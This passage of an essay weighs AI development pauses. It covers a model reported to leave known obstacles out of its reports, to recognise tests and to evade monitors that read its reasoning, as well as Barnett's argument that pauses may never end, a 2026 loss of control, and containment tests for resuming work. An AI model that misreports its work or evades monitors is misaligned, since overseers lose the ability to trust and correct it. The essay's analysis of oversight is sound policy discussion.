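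GPT-6.2 Astra, released after GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved, is harder to judge. OpenAI found that it did about as well as the older GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, including tests of autonomous work, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits OpenAI with reporting these results plainly but thinks that similar scores mean the company is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve. His argument is strong about monitoring. OpenAI relies on monitors to catch what containment and training miss, and a more capable model was better at avoiding those monitors. The company had added safeguards, and Mowshowitz accepts that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage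 for now. But if each model can do more damage than the last, doing no worse than the previous model is a weak condition for resuming development.

OpenAI promises to slow or stop work on any system that it can't sufficiently safeguard. It has kept that promise more than once, but it has a conflict of interest because it also decides which safeguards are sufficient. An outside judge would reduce that conflict. So would publishing the condition for resuming when a pause begins, since a company that later settled for less would have to explain why.

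### Never resuming

Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a contribution to the 2023 debate, raises the concern that a pause might never end. It distinguishes past moratoriums that ended soon, such as the one on recombinant DNA, from those that became lasting bans, such as the ones on above-ground nuclear tests and human cloning. Barnett gave a 10–50% chance that governments would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date.

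Governments might stop AI development indefinitely, either openly by law or by extending a pause that was meant to be short. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that became part of a complete phase-out. Governments could also leave AI legal but regulate it so strictly that nobody builds it. Barnett compared this with nuclear power in the United States, where capacity has hardly grown since 1990.

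He expected a temporary pause on AI to be extended by default. If the fear is that an AI will hide its intentions, nobody can strictly prove that it is safe, and he doubted that researchers could do so even in decades. Overhang would also make a pause more frightening to end the longer it lasted.

Keeping such a pause in force would also get harder every year. Barnett estimated in 2023 that human-level AI might eventually need only about 10²⁴ calculations to train, which cost around $1 million at the time. If an international ban made computing hardware eleven times as expensive, prices would return to their old level in seven to ten years at their historical rate of halving every two to three years. Better methods could cancel the increase sooner. Barnett cites computer vision research in which the computing needed halved every nine months, and at that rate it would take less than three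 years.

He concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably require a worldwide police state. He would accept a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he thought the arguments for one were too abstract, and he noted that GPT-4 seemed to understand ordinary morality and usually did what people wanted.

Defenders of the 2023 letter answered the worry about permanence by saying that no one should assume a pause would be temporary. They argued that developers shouldn't build the next system until they can show outside organisations that it is safe, however long that takes. This position is consistent, but its defenders accept Barnett's prediction and dispute only whether the result would be bad. Whether it would be bad depends on the size of the risk, as the earlier figures for a 30-year halt showed.

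People who favour a long halt can also question whether it would mean a police state. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would monitor large collections of advanced chips rather than private citizens. This would be far less intrusive, at least while dangerous AI still needs so many chips. The treaty comes closest to a police state in its ban on research that makes AI more capable.

Barnett's evidence about behaviour has held up less well, because the attacks of July 2026 provided the kind of observation of real systems that he found missing. They show that developers can temporarily lose control of an AI, but they don't show that this leads to catastrophe.

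The pauses of 2026 were much shorter than Barnett feared, but companies imposed them on themselves and lost money while they lasted. He was mainly concerned with governments, which face little commercial pressure to end a pause. The federal suspension of pathogen research, still in force after 18 months, is closer to the kind of pause he feared.

A well-written condition for resuming would answer part of his argument. Strict proof of safety may be impossible, but a developer can show that a model stayed contained in 3,000 realistic attempts to escape, or that monitors caught every failure in a replay. A law that pauses development could also expire on a set date unless legislators vote to renew it. Expiry makes a permanent ban less likely and an early restart more likely, so it suits a fault that engineers expect to repair within months. If a danger could kill everyone and nobody yet knows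 how to test for it, a government might reasonably require a vote to resume instead.
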